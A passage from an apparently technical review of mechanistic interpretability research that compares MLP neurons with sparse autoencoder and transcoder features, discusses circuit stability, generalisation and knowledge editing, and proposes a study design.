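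They abandoned the same exercise with neurons because essentially none of them were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced labels to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender bias, accuracy reached only 75.5%, because those neurons also helped to identify the profession. The test put neurons at a disadvantage, since they were again coordinates of arbitrary vectors, and 55 of them may account for much less of the behaviour than 55 features do. Arora and colleagues didn't repeat the test with MLP activations. Their smaller circuits might make the neurons easier to find, but ablating a neuron that responds to both gender and profession would still remove information about the profession.

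## What a learned dictionary adds and what it distorts

All the comparisons so far began with a known output. Arora and colleagues studied how a model chooses a verb, and Birardi studied how Gemma arrives at "Austin". A causal ranking needs such an output, whereas a dictionary is trained using only the model's activations on ordinary text. A researcher can therefore browse the dictionary's features and find a concept that nobody thought to test.

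Suppose a company wants to check a model that screens job applications for unwanted behaviour. If someone suspects that it penalises gaps in employment, they can write pairs of applications that differ only in the gap and rank neurons by their effect on the model's decision. Without a specific suspicion, they can't write such pairs, but with a dictionary they could run thousands of applications through the model and list the features whose activations differ most between accepted and rejected ones. One of those features might respond to the names of women's colleges.

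*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs by distinguishing tasks that start with a concept the researcher names, which the SAE has to detect or change, from discovery, where the concept is the output. It accepts that SAEs may be less effective at acting on known concepts, and argues that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks of that kind.

This is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs, but it doesn't show that discovery needs a dictionary. MLP neurons also have activations on every token before anyone chooses an output, so the company could list the neurons whose activations differ most between accepted and rejected applications. This list would help only if people could tell what those neurons represent.

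### Browsing neurons instead of features

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposed reading neurons after using a threshold to remove weak activations. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, neurons treated this way can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. They use a similar method, in which they count a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units and keep only the 50 or so strongest units in each layer at each token.

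They then tested how distinct these units are. In each trial, a language model was given ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to identify which of the two a further passage activated. When the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, the model distinguished neurons about as well as transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse with neurons. A neuron can therefore have a fairly clear meaning at its highest activations and several meanings at lower ones.

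This also matters for causal ranking, because δ×gradient can rank a neuron highly even when its activation is not near the top of its range. If the neuron's activation on the prompt is only moderate, the passages that activate it most may be a poor guide to what it is doing there.

Neurons also do well at detecting concepts that already have names. In a probing test, the researcher looks for units whose activations separate two sets of texts, such as toxic and harmless comments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) assembled 113 such tasks and found that SAEs did no better than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. Shabalin and Piotrowski reused the tasks to compare neurons with transcoder features. For each task, they chose the unit whose average activation differed most between the two sets and trained a classifier on it alone.

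Shabalin and Piotrowski scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Neurons averaged between 0.81 and 0.88 depending on the model, and scored 0.01 to 0.07 higher than transcoder features on all eight models. On Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, transcoder features scored higher on 18, and the rest were ties. They caution that some of the chosen neurons may only correlate with the concept and represent something else at their highest activations.

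Steering towards a named concept doesn't need a dictionary either. A researcher can average the activations on texts with the concept, do the same for texts without it, and add the difference to the residual stream. Ernst and colleagues got similar results by changing small sets of neurons. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, directions learned for a specific concept usually isolated it better than SAE features.

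The dictionary clearly outperformed neurons on two-word phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. Classifiers that used one neuron had average AUCs of 0.85–0.89, against 0.96–0.99 for one transcoder feature. With eight units each, the neurons almost matched the features, at 0.98–0.99. But the passage that most activated each chosen unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of the features and for none of the neurons.

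So the neurons jointly carried the information, but someone browsing them one at a time would never have discovered "social security". This is the study's best evidence that a dictionary aids discovery, but the benefit depends heavily on the dictionary. On Qwen 3 4B, the top passage matched for 21.7% of features in one transcoder and 2.6% in another with about the same AUC. The difference came from the training method.

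### Neurons in disguise

In a paper subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same behaviour with neurons and with transcoder features. They noticed that the transcoder circuit often contained near-duplicates of neurons in the other circuit.

To match features to neurons, they needed a single input direction for each neuron. A gated MLP neuron has two, $\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{up}}$. When the neuron is strongly active, SiLU passes the gate value $g$ through almost unchanged, so $h \approx g\,u$ and the gradient with respect to the input is

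$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} h \approx u\,\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{gate}} + g\,\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{up}}.$$

In most neurons $g$ is positive at high activations. When $u$ has about the same magnitude as $g$, the gradient points along $\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{up}} + \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{gate}}$ if $u$ is positive and along $\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{up}} - \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{gate}}$ if $u$ is negative. The neuron's positive and negative activations therefore have different input directions.

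A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder is close to one of these two directions and its decoder is close to the same neuron's output direction. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 in some tests and 0.7 in others. Both thresholds are strict, since two random directions in 2,560 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

The table shows how common neuron features were in six of the 13 transcoders, using the 0.7 threshold. "Active" gives neuron features as a percentage of all active features, counted over ordinary text.

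| Transcoder for | Dictionary, later half of layers | Active, earlier half | Active, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (smaller version) | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Across all 13 transcoders, neuron features made up 4–31% of the dictionary in the later half of the layers and 14–59% of the active features. They are active far more often than other features. The abstract describes them as a substantial fraction of active features in late layers, and the introduction gives a figure near 50%. At the stricter threshold, they made up more than 50% of active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. At a threshold of 0.6, their share two-thirds of the way through each model was 38–83%.

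In the layer examined most closely, a feature that matched a neuron was typically active about a third as often as that neuron. So for these features, much of what training the dictionary adds is a cut-off that removes the neuron's weaker activations. A researcher could get part of that benefit by setting a threshold on the neuron by hand.

Neuron features also played a part in some known behaviours. Earlier research by Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in three transcoders, and removing their contribution cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

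This may partly explain why Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits. They used SAEs on MLP outputs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained SAEs of that kind, about 4% of the features matched a neuron (at a looser threshold of 0.5), and those features accounted for 19% of the activity. This overlap is too small to be the whole explanation.

### What the unmatched features contain

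The overlap with neurons would hardly count against dictionaries if the other features cleanly described the model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran several tests of whether they do, with mixed results.

They first compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in every output coordinate for a tiny change in every input coordinate, on a particular token. If the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP, the two Jacobians should be similar. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, and all the other features together gave only about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the MLP's own neurons did better than the full transcoder. This comparison favours the neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, and keeping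 the strongest neurons keeps some of those terms exactly. The test also covers only tiny changes, and the researchers didn't check whether larger interventions on the other features would have the right effects.

The second test compared two transcoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights, or seeds. If a feature reflects something in the model, it should appear in both. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, roughly 2% of the dictionary. Features that reappeared supplied 14–30% of the activity, depending on dictionary size. Retraining one of these transcoders from a different seed would therefore change most of the features a researcher would read.

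These figures are for TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token. JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own threshold, behaved differently. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared across seeds but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features matched no neuron. This contradicts the abstract's claim that only neuron features have a stable correspondence with something in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they haven't worked out what these features are. Many of the public transcoders they studied use JumpReLU.

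A transcoder's initialisation also affects which dictionary it learns. When every encoder direction started close to a neuron's, the share of learned features whose encoders had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92% at a width of about 256,000, and training reached the same loss faster. Two very different dictionaries for the same layer can therefore score equally well on the training objective.

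A small example shows how the unmatched features can be useful. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". A causal ranking could find all three, but none would have a clean label. Someone who knew the prompt could still guess that they have "red" in common.

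One transcoder had two features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red", and neither was close enough to a neuron to count as a neuron feature. The decoder of one was roughly

$$0.68\,\mathbf{n}_1 + 0.38\,\mathbf{n}_2 + \text{two smaller terms},$$

where $\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{n}_2$ are the output directions of the "red/transparent" neuron and the colour neuron. The four neurons together approximated the feature with a cosine of 0.85, against 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The transcoder had found a combination that meant "red" and nothing else, which is exactly what people hope for from a dictionary. But on the same prompt, the circuit from the public Gemma Scope transcoder contained only neuron features for the original three neurons, including one that still mixed "red" with "transparent".

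Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar split when they replaced the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B altogether. Keeping only the strongest neurons disrupted the model badly at first. After they trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. They infer that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct makes no difference to behaviour. The comparison favours neurons, though, because the map was trained directly to match the original predictions, which the standard transcoder loss doesn't reward. Because the neurons needed this map, they also weren't a training-free replacement for the MLPs.

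### Models with known units

In an ordinary model nobody knows the right features, so it's impossible to check directly whether a dictionary has found them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this problem with a five-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a gate sets all but the eight most active to zero. The MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, as a dictionary assumes.

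The scores in the table measure how well the neurons can be described. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from the passages that activate it most, then used the description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activated the neuron. Ten of them did, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. Each score is an average over 100 randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
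| Dense, same language-modelling loss as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

When given the description of a neuron from the loss-matched dense model, the sorter classified about 12 of 20 passages correctly, compared with 17 for the sparse model. Extra width alone helped much less than the gate did.

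The dense scores count against browsing neurons, but they don't test causal localisation. Korznikov and colleagues drew the neurons at random, whereas causal localisation involves interpreting only the few that matter for an output. Those few might be easier to describe than average, as Marks and colleagues found for SAE features in circuits. They might also be harder to describe, if the neurons with large effects are the ones that take part in many computations. The test also requires a description that works on any text, while Birardi claims only that a neuron makes sense within a family of related prompts.

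In a second experiment, which does bear on causal ranking, the researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, then measured how the sparse neurons mapped onto the dense ones. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the average response to each sparse neuron, while it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of what each dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron responded to body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns.

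If real dense models work this way, an output that depended on one sparse feature would depend mainly on about 20 dense neurons. That list is short enough to read, but each neuron would have many other meanings. The dense layer learned only to imitate another layer, though, so an MLP trained as part of a language model may mix features in different proportions.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to test dictionaries. They gave an SAE and a transcoder the correct number of features and the correct number of active features per token, so either could in principle have recovered the true neurons exactly. They then matched each true neuron to the learned feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

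The SAE's reconstruction error was still only 3.8%, compared with 1% for the transcoder, so an SAE can have a low reconstruction error even when its features are largely wrong. The transcoder's advantage held across other sparsity levels and two other training methods. This makes sense, since the transcoder has to predict the output from the MLP's input and can't just re-encode a vector it has already seen. This is another reason why Arora and colleagues' comparison with SAEs may have been too favourable to neurons.

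Each step of causal localisation worked on the sparse model's own neurons without a dictionary, but training had already made those neurons readable. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach that level, and the median was 12.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, leaving about one non-zero weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task to a given standard. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss.

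One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole context. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model miscount, and their test confirmed this. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score.

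The 16-fold difference suggests that a dense model's circuits are more tangled than the tasks require, which fits the large number of connections in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits. Ranking neurons can't untangle these circuits, but weight-sparse training isn't an easy solution either. Gao and colleagues say their models are extremely inefficient to train and run and are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They also trained sparse models alongside "bridges" that translate to and from an existing dense model's activations, but they describe the results as preliminary.

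### Splitting, absorption and dominant features

A dictionary can be inaccurate in ways that its reconstruction error doesn't reveal. In feature splitting, several narrow features divide up the cases that a broader one would cover. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific feature already covers. A feature for American states might be active on every state but Texas, because a Texas feature already carries the information and the sparsity penalty discourages using both. Someone who read the general feature's top passages would label it "American states" without knowing that it misses Texas. A circuit for a question about Dallas would then seem not to use the fact that Texas is a state.

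Chanin and colleagues described both problems in *A is for Absorption* (2024), but they may be less severe in transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that neither problem appeared by default in their transcoders, though certain training changes could induce them. In a Gemma Scope transcoder, a matched neuron typically had two features, one for each sign. However, they found one neuron with two features for the same sign, and these peaked at slightly different positions along a line of text.

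The most active features cause a different problem. Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and measured the dominance of each feature, which is its share of the total activation on a given input:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_j |f_j(\mathbf{x})|}.$$

The SAEs had between 4,000 and 128,000 features. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an average input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. The most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates. Averaging interpretability over all features hides this, because thousands of clear but rarely active features outweigh the few unclear ones that are active all the time.

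Tests of descriptions can also miss rare polysemantic features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only one token in 10,000. A random sample of text may contain neither, in which case a description that mentions only Socrates would pass.

The same paper rejects neurons as units of explanation because superposition mixes several concepts in each one, but its results show that dominant SAE features can also mix concepts.

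SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens are hard to label from the passages that activate them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense features were accidents of training by removing their directions from the activations of Gemma-2-2B and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features, so the original ones must reflect something in the model. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how confident the model is in its next token.

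Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two features for one line, much as an MLP neuron uses positive and negative values. In some pairs, the meaning depends on the text. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with 11 such pairs and asked a language model judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge couldn't decide in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53–80% when they came from other passages.

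These features make sense within one context but not across contexts, the same limitation Birardi accepts for neurons. Training a dictionary reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Readable features with little effect

A feature can have a clear label and still make little difference to what the model does. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on features that respond to one word and its variants. These are among the easiest features to interpret, and it's obvious what removing one should do. The paper sets such features to zero in several models and SAEs and measures the logit of the corresponding word.

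Removing the features lowered the logit by a statistically significant amount in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE tested, but the effects were often small. Among features for ordinary nouns, which made up about half the total, only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1, a change that alters a word's odds by about 10%. For numbers the figure was 58%.

The results also depended on the choice of SAE. With Llama Scope, the collection that Arora and colleagues used, removing a feature often changed the logit, but in 96–98% of cases the word returned to within twice its previous rank, so a word that had been fifth would end up tenth or better. Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope features are locally redundant, whereas the model relies more on features from two other families of SAE. They tested whether the activation function, which decides which features are active,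 caused this difference, but changing only that function produced a difference in the opposite direction. Other aspects of training are therefore the most likely explanation, which means that how much a feature seems to matter to the model can depend on how the dictionary was trained.

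## What would show that the approach generalises

Two researchers who train dictionaries on the same model can end up with different features, but its neurons are the same for everyone. That is an advantage for neurons, but it doesn't tell us whether a finding about them on one set of prompts is true anywhere else. "Generalises" can mean any of these:

- The same neurons matter on new prompts for the same task.
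- A neuron's description is also correct on other tasks and on ordinary text.
- The method finds small, readable sets of neurons in other models.

None of these implies the others. A neuron might matter for every question about state capitals yet respond to something unrelated in a recipe. The method could also work in every model even if no two models shared a neuron.

### What researchers have tested

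Arora and colleagues provide most of the evidence that the same neurons matter on new prompts. Their agreement circuits of about 200 neurons worked on held-out sentences, but these followed the same four templates with different words. Outside grammar, they changed one neuron across 50 questions about state capitals, all in the same style. They also studied addition, antonyms in several languages and how a model represents its user, but only in case studies.

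Arora and colleagues also have some evidence on descriptions. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An earlier project had produced automatic descriptions of the model's neurons, choosing the best of 20 candidates for each neuron by how well another model could use them to predict its activations. Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

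This is encouraging, because the descriptions weren't written to explain the Dallas question. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers had excluded 12 neurons by hand. Some of the 23 make sense only to someone who knows the prompt. The "say Austin" group includes a neuron described as responding to words ending in "un", and the "Dallas" group includes one that responds mainly to Houston. The experiment also doesn't show whether the descriptions predict what these neurons do in other tasks.

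There is less evidence from other models. Arora and colleagues ran the agreement tests on three base models from two families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* tests its capitals prompts only on Gemma-2-2B.

### What an intervention shows about other prompts

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models into three levels, following Judea Pearl. An associational claim is, for example, that a neuron tends to be active when the model answers "Austin". An interventional claim is that changing the neuron changes the answer, on average over some set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is that one particular answer would have been different if the neuron had taken another value. Evidence at one level isn't enough to support a claim at a higher one.

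Patching a neuron is evidence of the patch's average effect across the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the effect will be the same on other prompts, or that the neuron is the only mechanism, because other neurons might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They think much of this reflects the field's unsettled vocabulary.

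A researcher can check a counterfactual about a single prompt by rerunning the prompt with one neuron changed. This is easier than in medicine, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time. It is harder to predict what the change will do on prompts that nobody has run.

Suppose the effect of changing a neuron depends on the prompt only through its type $s$, such as its template. The average effect over a set of prompts is then

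$$\tau = \sum_s p(s)\,\tau(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of prompts of type $s$ and $\tau(s)$ is the effect on that type. If the change raises a logit gap by 2.0 in direct questions and by 0.2 in stories, a test set with 90% direct questions gives an average of 1.82. Text with only 10% direct questions gives 0.38. Someone who has measured both effects can predict the second average by changing the weights. This works only if the test set covered every type of prompt in the new text, and if the effect within each type stays the same. Statisticians call this the problem of transportability, and Joshi and colleagues argue that model edits often fail to generalise because nobody checked these assumptions.

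A neuron's output direction is the same on every prompt, which is a reason to expect some transfer. But its δ×gradient score can change, because its activation may not differ between the prompts in a new pair, and later layers may respond differently to its output direction. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a case where the effect reversed. Patching a circuit that had been found to promote plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs in another.

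### New samples and new wordings

Most work on the stability of circuits concerns connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so it is only indirect evidence about neurons. Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. Two sets of 200 neurons with $k$ neurons in common have a Jaccard index of $k/(400-k)$, so an index of 0.8 means they share about 178.

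In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. An effect's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean. Attribution patching, which approximates these effects, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean, so it added noise to effects that already varied a lot.

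They then repeatedly resampled the same prompts with replacement and found a new circuit each time. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts. It's odd that resampling the original prompts gave less stable circuits than using new ones, since a new dataset of the same size should have about as much sampling noise. The conditions weren't fully comparable (the rewording test left out subject–verb agreement, for instance), so the differences may not mean much.

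The circuits were less stable in two one-billion-parameter Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is a bad sign for larger models. The circuits also depended on the choice of averaging and ablation. For one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one choice gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a strict standard for small circuits, because two circuits of seven connections that differ in one have an index of 6/8, or 0.75. Méloux and colleagues didn't test RelP, so we don't know whether Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuits would pass.

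Better scoring can remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues replaced IG-inputs with conductance, the version of integrated gradients that allows for uneven steps. They prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while integrated gradients may not. For example, suppose two activations both go from 0 to 1 as the input moves from one prompt to the other. The first follows $\alpha^2$ and contributes its square to the output, for a total change of 1. The second rises steadily and contributes 0.8 times its value, for a change of 0.8. IG-inputs multiplies each activation's total change by the average slope of the output with respect to that activation. This gives 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses the order. Conductance gives the exact changes, 1 and 0.8. In tests on several small models, circuits found with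 conductance were at least as stable between samples as those from integrated gradients, and often more so.

Circuits for the same task can differ between templates. Wu and colleagues located a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences. The templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in another small model. Arora and colleagues' held-out sentences kept the same templates, so they were an easier test than new wordings would have been.

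Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in endless ways. Their experiments don't settle whether this is true for neurons, since two templates could use different connections between blocks but many of the same neurons inside them. If the templates fall into a few groups, a researcher can also study each group. But the problem may remain in more interpretable models. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

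*Certified Circuits* (2026) reduces the instability by leaving out borderline components. It repeats the search with random parts of the dataset deleted and keeps only the components selected often enough. In image classifiers, the resulting circuits were highly stable over 40 runs with different random seeds. The same rule could give a stable list of neurons, but the neurons it leaves out may still matter as a group.

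### Overlap between tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks, using both RelP and integrated gradients. The circuits overlapped substantially in every model at the level of whole components. With integrated gradients, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard index of at least 0.62, and two of the circuits were identical. At the level of neurons, the index was at most 0.19, except between the easy and hard sets of school science questions, where it was 0.35–0.56.

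Measuring which components two tasks share isn't very informative, because each MLP block does so many things that most tasks need every block. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), every circuit included every MLP. Tasks that use the same components can still use different neurons within them.

Any overlap needs a comparison with chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 200 have on average

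$$\frac{200 \times 200}{458{,}752} \approx 0.09$$

neurons in common, and most such pairs have none. If the circuits for verb agreement and state capitals shared ten neurons, this would be more than 100 times the chance level, even though their Jaccard index would be only 0.03. With larger circuits, chance matters more. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports overlaps of 13–18% between circuits that each contain 5% of a model's parameters, where chance would give 5%.

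Random sets of neurons are an easy baseline to beat because some neurons affect almost any output. Ernst and colleagues found 81 neurons in more than 80% of their steering sets. Two tasks that share only such neurons may have no specific mechanism in common. A stricter baseline would choose neurons at random but favour those that often rank highly on unrelated tasks.

Low overlap between the top neurons for different tasks would make a single behaviour easier to explain, since its top neurons would be fairly specific to it. But every new task would need a new ranking and new descriptions. Overlap also doesn't show whether descriptions transfer, because a neuron could affect two tasks for unrelated reasons, or keep the same meaning in a task where it has no effect.

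The number of attention heads that two tasks share can also vary with the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the ten most important heads for the gift-giving task with those for a task about coloured objects. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

### Do the same neurons appear in other models?

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. It correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as counterparts in the other models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations.

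*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025) tracked universal neurons at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Most remained universal, especially in deeper layers, and ablating them significantly affected the models' predictions.

A list of important neurons from one model is unlikely to be much use in another, even if the models differ only in their random seed. The method could still transfer, since a researcher can rank each model's neurons separately. A dictionary also normally has to be trained separately for each model.

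These findings suggest an easy test of whether causal ranking selects readable neurons, which is to count how many of the top 200 neurons for a task are universal. If the share is close to 1–5%, the ranking doesn't favour universal neurons. If it is much higher, the ranking tends to find neurons that training produces reliably, and these are usually the ones people can interpret.

### Finding a fact and editing it

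An earlier debate about editing facts is a warning about what localisation can show. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to measure how much information about a fact the model carries at each layer. They added noise to the name of a subject such as Paris, so the model no longer completed "Paris is located in" correctly. They then restored the original MLP outputs over a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

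If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing the model there should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer to insert a false fact, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

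ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum improvement on average in every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. This can't fully account for how poorly tracing predicted editing success. Across all the editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left tracing far more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the model was trained to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which made the editing problem resemble tracing.

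Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information but not where to change it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that some localisation methods do help. Edits were more robust when researchers fine-tuned only the parts they had identified as the source of a fact, in that the old answer was less likely to return when they asked in another format or tried to retrain the model on it. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as success, because an edit almost anywhere can change the answer to one prompt, while an edit at the source is more likely to work on others. But Hase and colleagues also tested simple paraphrases, and tracing was no better at predicting success on those.

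Both papers study lasting changes to weights, whereas δ×gradient predicts the effect of temporarily changing an activation. They still imply that flipping an answer by changing the top-ranked neurons doesn't show that those neurons stored it. A useful test would be to adjust an equal number of lower-ranked neurons until they flip the answer too, then see which set still flips it when the prompt is reworded.

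### A proposed study

None of these experiments separates the choice of units from the rule for selecting them. The design proposed below would, though its thresholds are judgement calls.

The study would compare four kinds of unit: MLP neurons, SAE features, transcoder features and randomly rotated neurons. The rotated neurons are the coordinates obtained by multiplying each layer's MLP activations by a random rotation matrix. As in the two-neuron example, the rotation changes only how the total δ×gradient score is split between units. If rotated neurons did as well as ordinary ones, the study would give no reason to prefer the model's own neurons over a random rotation of them.

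Researchers would select units of each kind in three ways:

- **Causal:** the units with the largest estimated effects on the output, checked by exact patching.
- **Activation-matched random:** random units from the same layers and token positions, with similar activations and similar δs.
- **Largest activation:** the units that are most active on the prompt.

This makes 12 combinations. Each would use the same numbers of units (say 10, 50 and 200), the same number of example passages and the same total description length. If a neuron's positive and negative activations get separate descriptions, they count as two units. The circuits would exclude SAE and transcoder error terms. Using at least two separately trained dictionaries of each type would show how much the results depend on training.

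To test whether the approach generalises, researchers would fix the tasks, prompts and layers in advance. Grammatical agreement, factual recall, arithmetic and refusal would be a reasonable start, each with ten or more prompt templates, half of them held out for testing. The models should come from at least three families and include several versions of one model trained from different random seeds.

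The researchers would test each circuit's faithfulness on new words in the old templates, then on new templates, and report completeness as well. Every combination needs the same kind of ablation, because the choice of ablation can change the result. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit with 70% of a model's neurons got a perfect score in a patching test but only 0.24 when everything outside it was set to zero. The scores should also be ratios of averages, as in Arora and colleagues' formula. Wu and colleagues found one sentence on which a circuit's faithfulness differed from the ideal of 1 by about 80. They attribute such extreme values mainly to sentences where the full model has hardly any preference, which puts the score's denominator close to zero.

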